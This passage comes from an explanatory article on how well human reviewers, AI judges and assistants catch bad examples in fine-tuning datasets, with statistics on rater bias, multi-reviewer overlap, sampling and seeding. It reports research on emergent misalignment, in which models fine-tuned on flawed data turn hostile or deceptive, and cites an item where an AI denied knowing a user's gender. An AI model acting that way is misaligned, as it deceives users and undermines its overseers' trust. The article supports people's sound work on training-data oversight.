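The assertive outputs contained the most errors, but raters marked the fewest in them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the sample covered several styles and probably included only about 60 outputs in each. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

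Inattention is also a poor explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking's team included some answers written for a different request, and raters scored them lower than the matching answer over 97% of the time. The raters also marked these mismatched answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgements. If so, a fluent, relevant answer would also seem more factual than it is.

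In signal detection terms, a confident tone may make reviewers less suspicious of good and bad answers alike, which has the same effect as raising their threshold for flagging an answer. It could also reduce their sensitivity, or ability to tell good answers from bad, and the published rates can't distinguish the two effects. Either effect would apply at almost full strength to a reviewer of fine-tuning data. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the subtly wrong advice in Wang's collection, so a reviewer could not expect the bad answers to sound less confident, whether they made up 1% of the batch or nearly all of it.

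### Expecting the answer to be right

A reviewer's beliefs about a source affect how they check its work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people judged an AI's answers to two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

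In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, including one it had originally answered wrongly. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. On the question the chatbot had answered wrongly, 72 participants (37.5%) reached the correct answer. Even this overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. Only 40 participants found it by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information. Across all questions, participants were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always agreed with the AI. Those who first read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

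The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. After reading GPT-4's answers, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes online per question. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true of the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia's team suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This is plausible because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone who looked up the nosebleed advice would soon confirm that aspirin thins the blood, which is why the advice is bad. But misleading search results could produce the same pattern even if people weren't biased. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were about as accurate as the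 rest, but ten is too few to settle the question.

Either explanation would apply to data review, where the reviewer normally reads the answer before checking it. If 1% of the examples are bad, a reviewer who believes that answers are usually right is correct, and experience will reinforce the belief. If nearly every example is bad, the belief is wrong, but a reviewer who checks individual claims could still find plenty of support for it.

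### An AI's verdict on the same work

Reviewers sometimes see a verdict as well as an answer, for example when software has already scored the data. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the grade should have been 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it should have been 2. Half the teachers believed a colleague had given the grade, and the other half believed an AI had.

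Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the correct one. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when they thought the grade came from a colleague and 1.58 when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, which doesn't mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected it. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

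Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people interpret strictness as competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

The list made the right grade easy to work out, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain these errors. For data review, the label effect seems more relevant to false alarms than to misses. A reviewer might accept a filter's unduly harsh verdict and delete a good example. Bad examples get through when the verdict is too lenient, and teachers gave the AI no extra deference on lenient grades. They still corrected those grades poorly, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points away from the right grade on average, when leaving the grade alone would have put them 3 points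 away.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could likewise rely too much on their own first impression of an answer and also check it less because a filter had passed it.

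### Time, pay and shortcuts

Raters often don't have time to look up facts. Hosking's team paid raters 60 pence to check a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and median pay across their experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater would have had less than three minutes for both outputs, including any searches. A reviewer who earns a fixed amount per training example would face the same time pressure, and the effect would be greatest in the middle range, where errors take the longest to confirm.

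Extra time alone is not enough. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes per question and still grew more confident in wrong answers, and Kunar's team report that forcing people to respond more slowly did little to reduce the prevalence effect. Bonuses can help if they reward finding the rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people spotted rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, though rarity affected performance more than reward did. A bonus for every correct verdict would be a mistake in a batch with 1% bad examples, because a reviewer could earn 99% of the bonuses by approving everything.

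Some raters don't do the work themselves. The journalist Joseph Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to complete their tasks. One contractor said that people did it "all the time". Other contractors check by eye for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, because the rules forbid them to use AI-detection software. Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

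These anecdotes don't show how common the behaviour is, but it could easily happen in dataset review, which is similar work for similar pay. A rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict might catch more errors than they would alone, but the developer would be paying for human judgement and getting the chatbot's. If two raters used the same chatbot, their agreement would wrongly look like independent confirmation.

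Reviewers who approve everything unread do more obvious harm, but a few of them would not ruin a review. If one reviewer in ten did this and the rest caught 77% of bad examples, the overall catch rate would be about 70%. More than a third of reviewers would have to do it to bring the rate down to 50%. In the worked example, a conscientious reviewer's catch rate dropped to 50% just from raising the bar from 0.75 to 1.5.

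## Do more reviewers, better instructions or AI assistants help?

A second reviewer who also reads everything can catch bad examples that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses half the bad examples and their misses are unrelated, the second would catch half of what the first missed, and together they would catch 75%. Real pairs usually catch less, because the examples the first reviewer missed are disproportionately the hard ones.

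### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose half the bad examples in a dataset are easy, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one. The other half are hard, with a 10% chance. One reviewer would catch 45% of all the bad examples on average. Two reviewers would both miss 4% of the easy examples (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of the hard ones (0.9 × 0.9), so together they would catch 57.5%. A developer who knew only the 45% figure and assumed the reviewers' misses were independent would expect them to catch 70%.

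| Reviewers | Easy examples caught | Hard examples caught | All caught | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 57.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 83% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 47% | 73% | 97% |

The reviewers in this example never talk to each other and share no biases. They miss the same training examples only because some are hard for everybody. If they also shared a false belief, such as that MD5 is safe for storing passwords, adding reviewers would help even less.

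The table counts an example as caught if anyone flags it, so false alarms also increase with each added reviewer. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of good examples by mistake, at least one of two reviewers will flag 19% of them, and at least one of three will flag 27%. Requiring a majority vote among three would cut the false-alarm rate to about 3%, but it would catch only 46% of the bad examples, barely more than one reviewer would. Voting is a poor choice for someone worried about the middle range, because it raises the catch rate on easy examples from 80% to 90% but lowers it on hard ones from 10% to 3%.

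Majority votes by real reviewers are also less accurate than they would be if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), 475 people judged whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time.

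How much extra reviewers help depends on the task. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, with three people judging each item in each version of the experiment. When they had to decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, single raters were right 82.9% of the time and committees of three 84.7%. The committees would have reached about 92% if their members' mistakes had been unrelated. When raters had to decide whether an AI's message was deceptive, voting raised accuracy only from 45.8% to 46.9%. But on factual questions with open answers, it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 80.4%, about as much as expected if mistakes were unrelated. People who get an open question wrong can give different wrong answers, which splits the wrong vote, while reviewers who wrongly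 approve a bad example all give the same answer.

### Giving reviewers different things to look for

When several people inspect the same software document, they can find far more errors together than one reviewer, though some groups still miss most of them. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists the results of 16 inspections in which professionals at a NASA software laboratory spent about two hours reading a specification with known errors. In one inspection, six reviewers found between 6 and 13 of the 30 errors each, an average of 28%. Together they found 23, or 77%, close to the 26 or so expected if their misses had been unrelated. In another, a team of six found only 6 of 18 errors.

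In half the inspections, reviewers read in their usual way. In the other half, they used perspective-based reading, in which different reviewers concentrate on different types of error. By Padberg's counts, the teams using this method found 136 of 179 errors (76%), and the others found 123 of 179 (69%). Practice may explain part of the difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that the reviewers did their ordinary reading in an earlier session, before they tried the new method.

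Giving two reviewers different instructions is a sensible way to use the second reviewer's time. In the code-review experiments, programmers caught far more security problems when told to look for them, but two reviewers given the same instruction will tend to find the same things. One reviewer of medical answers could check each factual claim while another asks what a doctor would have added, since people notice omissions least. Nobody seems to have tested splitting the work this way on fine-tuning data.

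### Estimating the errors that nobody found

When two people review the same material separately, the overlap between their finds gives some indication of how much they both missed. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers began using the method in the 1970s, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its introduction to software inspection to 1992.

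For two reviewers the calculation is simple. If one finds *n*₁ errors, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* errors are on both lists, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The second reviewer caught *m* of the *n*₁ errors the first reviewer found. If the second reviewer caught the same fraction of all the other errors, the total number of errors is *n*₂ divided by *m*/*n*₁.

This method underestimates how many errors remain because the errors a reviewer has already found are easier than average. Suppose there are 1,000 bad examples, half easy and half hard, as above. Each reviewer finds 450, and 325 of these are the same (320 easy and 5 hard). The formula estimates a total of 450 × 450 / 325, or about 623. The reviewers have found 575 different bad examples between them, so the developer would conclude that about 48 remain, when the true number is 425. The second reviewer caught 72% of what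 the first had found but only 45% of all the bad examples, and the formula treats these two rates as equal.

Estimates from inspections of real documents also tend to be too low. Briand and colleagues found this when they tested several versions of the method on the NASA inspections that used ordinary reading, where they knew how many errors each document contained. The estimates were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet, and got better results by adding a correction based on experience.

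Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with two reviewers, it takes the number of different errors found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found. In the example this gives 575 + 125 = 700, which is better but still 300 short. Padberg considers the existing methods too unreliable for practical use, partly because they sometimes produce estimates that are far off, without any indication that this has happened.

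The estimated total can also be too high if reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, because they will flag few of the same examples. False alarms have the same effect, since two people's mistaken objections often fall on different examples, so someone would have to confirm the flags before doing the calculation. If two reviewers with the same instructions still have little overlap after that, there is good reason to think that many bad examples remain. A large overlap is much less informative, because reviewers who miss the same kinds of error would produce it too.

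### Raters with an AI assistant

A second reviewer would be more useful if it made different mistakes from the first, and an AI model might do so. Shi and colleagues tested this with eight datasets on subjects such as cultural facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions. To make the tasks hard for models, they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

Without help, committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. Sonnet's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while the committees' mistakes had a correlation of 0.41 with either model's. A human reviewer therefore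 complements an AI model better than a second model does, at least for these two models.

The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee accuracy | No assistance | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
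|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, but they offset this on the items the model got right, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's.

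The row on unsafe plans is the closest to data review, because reviewers should reject every plan in it. The committees' miss rate rose from about 10% to 19% with candidate answers and to 15% with smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans also rose, so the assistance may have made raters more willing to approve plans in general without making them worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues treat these figures as observational comparisons, not as proof that the assistance caused the changes. They collected each condition in a separate study with different people, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. This matters a good deal for the robot tasks, where only 11 people did the unassisted version. Each of them made about 175 judgements, compared with about 91 for each of the 21 people with candidate answers and about 45 for each of the 43 with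 smaller questions. The unassisted raters therefore had much more practice, and a few unusually careful people among the 11 could have raised the score.

Deference is still a plausible explanation, given how the raters used the assistance. In one deception item, an AI had given a user an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception, after 22 to 50 seconds. Sonnet's candidates included the right answer, but two of the three assisted raters chose a wrong one. Across the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its rationales must have been persuasive on their own.

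Gemini's smaller questions were supposed to direct raters' effort to where the model's confidence was low. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were therefore mostly reading a model's finished work, and people tend to look for confirmation when they do that.

### Where assistance helped

Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy on the bias dataset by more than 30 points. The dataset's questions, drawn from legislation and medical sources, ask when it is right to treat groups of people differently. In the test portion, committees were right 37.9% of the time without assistance, 69.0% with Sonnet's candidates and 72.4% with Gemini's questions. Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini alone 72.4%, so a developer would have done at least as well by using the model's answers without the raters. The test portion has only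 58 questions, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

On factual questions, by contrast, Sonnet's candidates lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assistant could not search the web. Both results fit a pattern of raters moving towards the assistant's answers, which helped when the assistant was more accurate than they were and hurt otherwise.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions the model was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Almost all the reliable improvement came from questions the model had right, where people gained 17.4 points. Their 5.3-point gain on questions it had wrong could easily have been chance.

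AI assistance can also mislead people with professional training. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop would mean that they could no longer tell emergencies from other cases. Nurses without AI had easily handled many of the cases in which participants were misled.

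### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues looked for a form of help that people would not over-trust. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, a much higher share than the raters did. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for majority votes of unaided people. Using the majority votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

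Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, only search results and selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 61.5% for raters without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to up to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

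The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used for scoring. Some of the raters had also taken part in earlier rounds and had become better at the task.

Practice also changed how much AI assistance helped. In a later round, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer measurably improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. An assistant that helps new contractors may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

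Neither warnings nor bonus pay stopped raters from over-relying on the AI. Jain's team told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This offer did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, though unaided raters with the offer did somewhat better than those without it on the sentences the AI had wrong (67.1% against 61.4%).

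Evidence can mislead as well. In the nursing experiment, annotations that highlighted parts of a patient's record without giving a prediction had the same effect, but weaker. A quotation that supports only the true part of a wrong answer, as in the nosebleed advice, could make that answer more convincing.

Sending only doubtful cases to people also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors, because a bad example that the model approves with high confidence would never reach a person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

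### When an assistant suits data review

An assistant affects the catch rate in two ways. Reviewers may catch more of the bad examples it flags, and they may catch fewer of those it approves. If it flags a share *s* of the bad examples, then

change in catch rate = *s* × gain on flagged examples − (1 − *s*) × loss on approved examples.

The same calculation explains why accuracy hardly changed in Shi's experiment. Committees gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 points on the 34.7% it got wrong, a net loss of 0.8 points that matches the fall from 62.5% to 61.7%. If reviewers of training data gained and lost by the same amounts, assistance like Sonnet's would help only when the model flagged more than about 69% of the bad examples. For assistance like Gemini's, the threshold is about 56%. These thresholds are rough because they come from tasks that mixed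 good and bad items, but they show why a model that catches half the bad examples could make a reviewer less accurate.

A stronger model would clear the threshold more easily, but people might also learn to trust it more and check its approvals less. The developer can avoid much of this problem by hiding the approvals from reviewers. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 bad examples, the developer deletes everything flagged, and a person reads the rest without knowing that a model has passed them. If that person catches 36.7% of the remaining 40, the rate for Shi's unassisted committees on Sonnet's mistakes, the model and the person together catch about 75. If the person sees the model's reasons for approval and catches only 20.6%, the total is about 68.

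This arrangement produces more false alarms, because the model and the person each add their own. People can help reduce these by rechecking what the model flagged, much as OpenAI's contractors mostly removed false complaints from CriticGPT's critiques. A reviewer who defers to the model at that stage will delete some good examples, which is usually less harmful than approving bad ones.

None of this works unless the model catches errors that people miss. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors do no better together than alone if they catch the same 60%, and a model from the same family as the one that wrote the bad answers might well approve them. A developer can test this by planting errors, including some that the model is known to approve, and comparing how many of those reviewers catch with and without its help. If reviewers catch fewer of the errors the model approves, an average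 over all the planted errors could hide that loss, as the overall scores did in Shi's experiment.

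## Can checking a sample show that a whole dataset is bad?

If a developer deletes only the examples that reviewers flag, any bad examples the reviewers miss stay in the dataset. A developer can also have reviewers read a random sample and reject the whole dataset if they flag too much of the sample. This can work even if reviewers miss most of the errors.

A reviewer might catch 40% of bad examples and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, which would not be unusual among the raters, programmers and doctors in the experiments above. If every example in a dataset is bad, this reviewer would flag about 40 of the first 100, compared with about 10 in a clean dataset. Deleting only the flagged examples would leave about 60% of the dataset, all of it bad, but the developer could discard everything on the evidence of the high flag rate.

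### How many flags to expect

A randomly chosen example is bad with probability *b*, the bad share, and the reviewer then flags it with probability *c*, the catch rate. It is good with probability 1 − *b*, and the reviewer then flags it with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. So

expected flag rate = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* = *f* + *b*(*c* − *f*).

If reviewers flag 40% of bad examples (*c*) and 10% of clean ones (*f*), they should flag about 10 examples in a sample of 100 if the dataset is clean, 13 if 10% of it is bad, and 40 if all of it is bad.

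The actual number of flags will vary by chance. Suppose the developer rejects any dataset with 16 or more flags in 100 examples. This rule would reject a clean dataset about 4% of the time, a wholly bad one practically always, and one that is 10% bad only about 22% of the time. Fewer than 100 examples are enough to detect a wholly bad dataset. If the reviewer reads 20 examples and the developer rejects at five or more flags, the rule would reject a clean dataset 4% of the time and a wholly bad one 95% of the time.

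NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the sample needed to tell two rates apart. If *p*₀ is the flag rate for clean data and *p*₁ is the rate for the dataset the developer wants to detect, then

*N* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The two constants set a 5% chance of rejecting a clean dataset and an 80% chance of rejecting the bad one. For flag rates of 10% and 13%, the required sample is about 670 examples, or about 700 with the handbook's recommended correction. The table uses the uncorrected formula for other shares of bad examples.

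| Bad share | Expected flags per 100 | Examples to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3 | about 62,000 |
| 5% | 11.5 | about 2,600 |
| 10% | 13 | about 670 |
| 25% | 17.5 | about 120 |
| 50% | 25 | about 33 |

Each time the share of bad examples halves, the reviewer must check roughly four times as many examples, so this reviewer could not detect a 1% bad share in a dataset of 6,000 even by checking every one. The reviewer needs only about 120 examples to detect a 25% bad share, the lowest at which Wang's team might have seen misalignment in their mixtures.

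Sampling each source of data separately helps. Suppose ten contractors each wrote a tenth of a dataset and one of them supplied only bad answers. The dataset is 10% bad, so a sample from the whole would need about 670 examples. Reading 20 from each contractor, or 200 in all, gives a 95% chance of exposing the bad one. At least one of the other nine also has about a one-in-three chance of failing by chance, so the developer should read more of a contractor's work before rejecting it.

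Manufacturers have long accepted or rejected whole batches of parts based on the number of defects in a sample. The standard theory assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) report in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that inspectors' errors make a sampling plan accept bad batches and reject good ones more often than that theory predicts. They found that majority votes among several inspectors still worked well even when error rates were fairly high.

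Majority voting works better for judging a whole dataset than for choosing which examples to delete, where it misses too many of the hard ones. If three reviewers with the rates above read each example and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority catches 35% of bad examples and wrongly flags only 2.8% of good ones. They would then need to read about 210 examples to tell a dataset that is 10% bad from a clean one. That takes about 640 individual verdicts, slightly fewer than the 670 needed from a single reviewer.

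### If the false-alarm rate is wrong

These calculations assume that the developer knows how often reviewers flag clean data of the same kind. Suppose the developer believes the rate is 10%, but for this subject and style of answer it is 13%. A clean dataset would then produce 13 flags per 100 examples, which is what the developer expects from a dataset that is 10% bad. A larger sample makes the developer more likely to reject the clean dataset, and with 670 examples this would happen about 80% of the time.

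An error in the catch rate does less damage to the decision. If the flag rate is clearly above the false-alarm rate, the dataset contains bad examples, whatever share of them the reviewer catches. The developer needs the catch rate to plan the sample and to estimate how many bad examples there are. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

estimated bad share = (flag rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

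Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a flag rate of 13%, the estimated share of bad data is 10% if the false-alarm rate *f* is 10%, but about 7% if *f* is 11% and 13% if *f* is 9%. A one-point error in *f* moves the estimate by about three points because the formula divides by the gap between *c* and *f*, which is only 0.3 here. The same error would move the estimate more for a reviewer with a smaller gap.

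The gap can vary widely between sources of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark two models' answers to the same test questions. In biology, one judge had a gap of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The other judge's gaps were 0.38 and 0.09. In mathematics, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These judges were AI models, but people's error rates also depend on how an answer is written, as the experiment with confident and cautious wording showed. A developer who measured reviewers' error rates on one model's answers should therefore measure them again when the data comes from another model. An industrial sampling standard from ASTM (2023) likewise allows for inspectors' mistakes only if their error rate is reliably known.

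### Seeding the queue with known examples

A developer can measure both rates directly by mixing in examples whose quality it already knows, without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers flag 30 of 300 known good examples and 20 of 50 known bad ones, the false-alarm rate is about 10% and the catch rate about 40%. Researchers used much the same method when they slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal workload.

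Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertainty about the two rates affects the final estimate when the reviewer is an AI judge. The same mathematics applies to people. In the notation used here, with a sample of *n* examples, *m*₀ good seeds and *m*₁ bad seeds, and *F* for the flag rate, the estimated bad share has a variance of roughly

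[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *b*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* − *f*)².

If reviewers read 670 examples from a dataset that is 10% bad, along with 100 good and 100 bad seeds, the standard error of the estimated bad share is about 10 percentage points, as large as the share itself. Most of this error comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Using 1,000 good seeds would cut the standard error to about 5 points, while using 1,000 bad seeds would barely change it. Someone checking a dataset that is probably mostly sound should therefore use mostly good seeds. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

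They also show that the share of bad examples among the seeds doesn't have to match the dataset's, as long as the reviewer's error rates depend only on whether an example is good or bad. That assumption is less safe for people, who are less likely to flag any given example when bad ones are rare. The seeds should go into the same queue as the sample, so that reviewers apply the same standard to both, and few enough of them should be bad that they don't change how common bad examples seem.

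The good seeds must also be free of errors. If 5% of them contain errors that nobody noticed, reviewers will flag about 11.5% of the good seeds, the same rate expected from a dataset that is 5% bad, so such a dataset would look clean. Bad seeds are hard to choose because the developer has to guess what kind of error the dataset might contain. Programmers' catch rates ranged from 3% to 65% depending on the flaw, so the catch rate for seeds with textbook SQL injection would be a poor guide to the catch rate for a dataset full of logged passwords.

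A wrong guess about the catch rate matters most when reviewers flag little or nothing. If a reviewer with a 40% catch rate finds nothing in 100 examples, the share of bad examples is probably below about 7%, since a higher share would produce at least one flag 95% of the time. But if the real catch rate is 3%, even a dataset with only bad examples would produce no flags about 5% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns and reported no failures in one batch. The paper concludes that such a result cannot establish an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

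Sampling also fails when reviewers can hardly tell good answers from bad. Wen's readers were roughly in this position after RLHF with the general reward model. If reviewers catch 30% of bad answers and wrongly flag 26% of good ones, they would need to check about 770 examples to tell a wholly bad dataset from a clean one. A four-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate would hide the difference completely.

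### Would a reviewer foresee the broad effect?

A reviewer may find the errors in a dataset and still consider them tolerable. A developer who learns that a tenth of the advice in a car-maintenance dataset is poor might keep the dataset, expecting nothing worse than a model that is sometimes wrong about cars. To reject it for safety reasons, someone would have to foresee that training on it could also make the model behave badly on other subjects.

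Specialists did not find this obvious in early 2025. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler and want to harm humans* reports that Betley's group discovered the effect by chance. Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. They rated the real results "highly surprising", particularly the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and a surprise rating is vaguer than a probability forecast. Still, a contractor checking Python code would have been less likely than these researchers to expect the result.

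The survey is also out of date in one respect, because the effect is now well known and a developer can tell reviewers about it. Knowing which datasets will cause it is harder, as the contrast between the insecure code and its educational version showed. Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, listed predicting such behaviour as an open problem.

Judging a dataset from a sample is hard partly because the outcome depends on things a reviewer would not think to check or cannot see. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to erase a model's misalignment almost immediately. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on unsafe medical advice. The more often a model gave unsafe answers to medical questions, the more often it did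 so on do-it-yourself questions, and models of different sizes and families followed nearly the same curve. The training method also mattered, since a model could learn the unsafe medical advice with much less effect on other subjects when the researchers updated only its last three layers. Because the same data can have a broad or a narrow effect, the curve can help with prediction only after someone has fine-tuned a model and measured its answers.

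### Forecasts by AI systems

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could predict the effect from the data before training. The experiments included no human forecasters, so the results do not show how well people would do.

The researchers wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour more common. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misbehaviour, with one misaligned option in each question. They counted a misbehaviour as more common if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than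 before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would produce.

They scored forecasters by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher risk to a random case in which the misbehaviour emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a forecaster could score 1 while giving every case a probability above 90%.

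Leading AI models that read 100 examples and a description of the task scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers gave two models more examples, and neither improved. They then built a system in which one model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these two scores with how often that misbehaviour emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. The system scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not been trained on.

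Much of that score could be reached without reading the data. Predictions based only on how often each misbehaviour occurred in other runs scored 0.713, higher than any model that read the examples without further help. Adding the target model's own starting rate raised this to 0.736. But for a given model, both rates are the same whatever the dataset, so they cannot help a developer decide which of two datasets is more dangerous. That requires reading the data, and a short report on a sample seems to have been enough to make the comparison useful.

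### Finding the responsible examples

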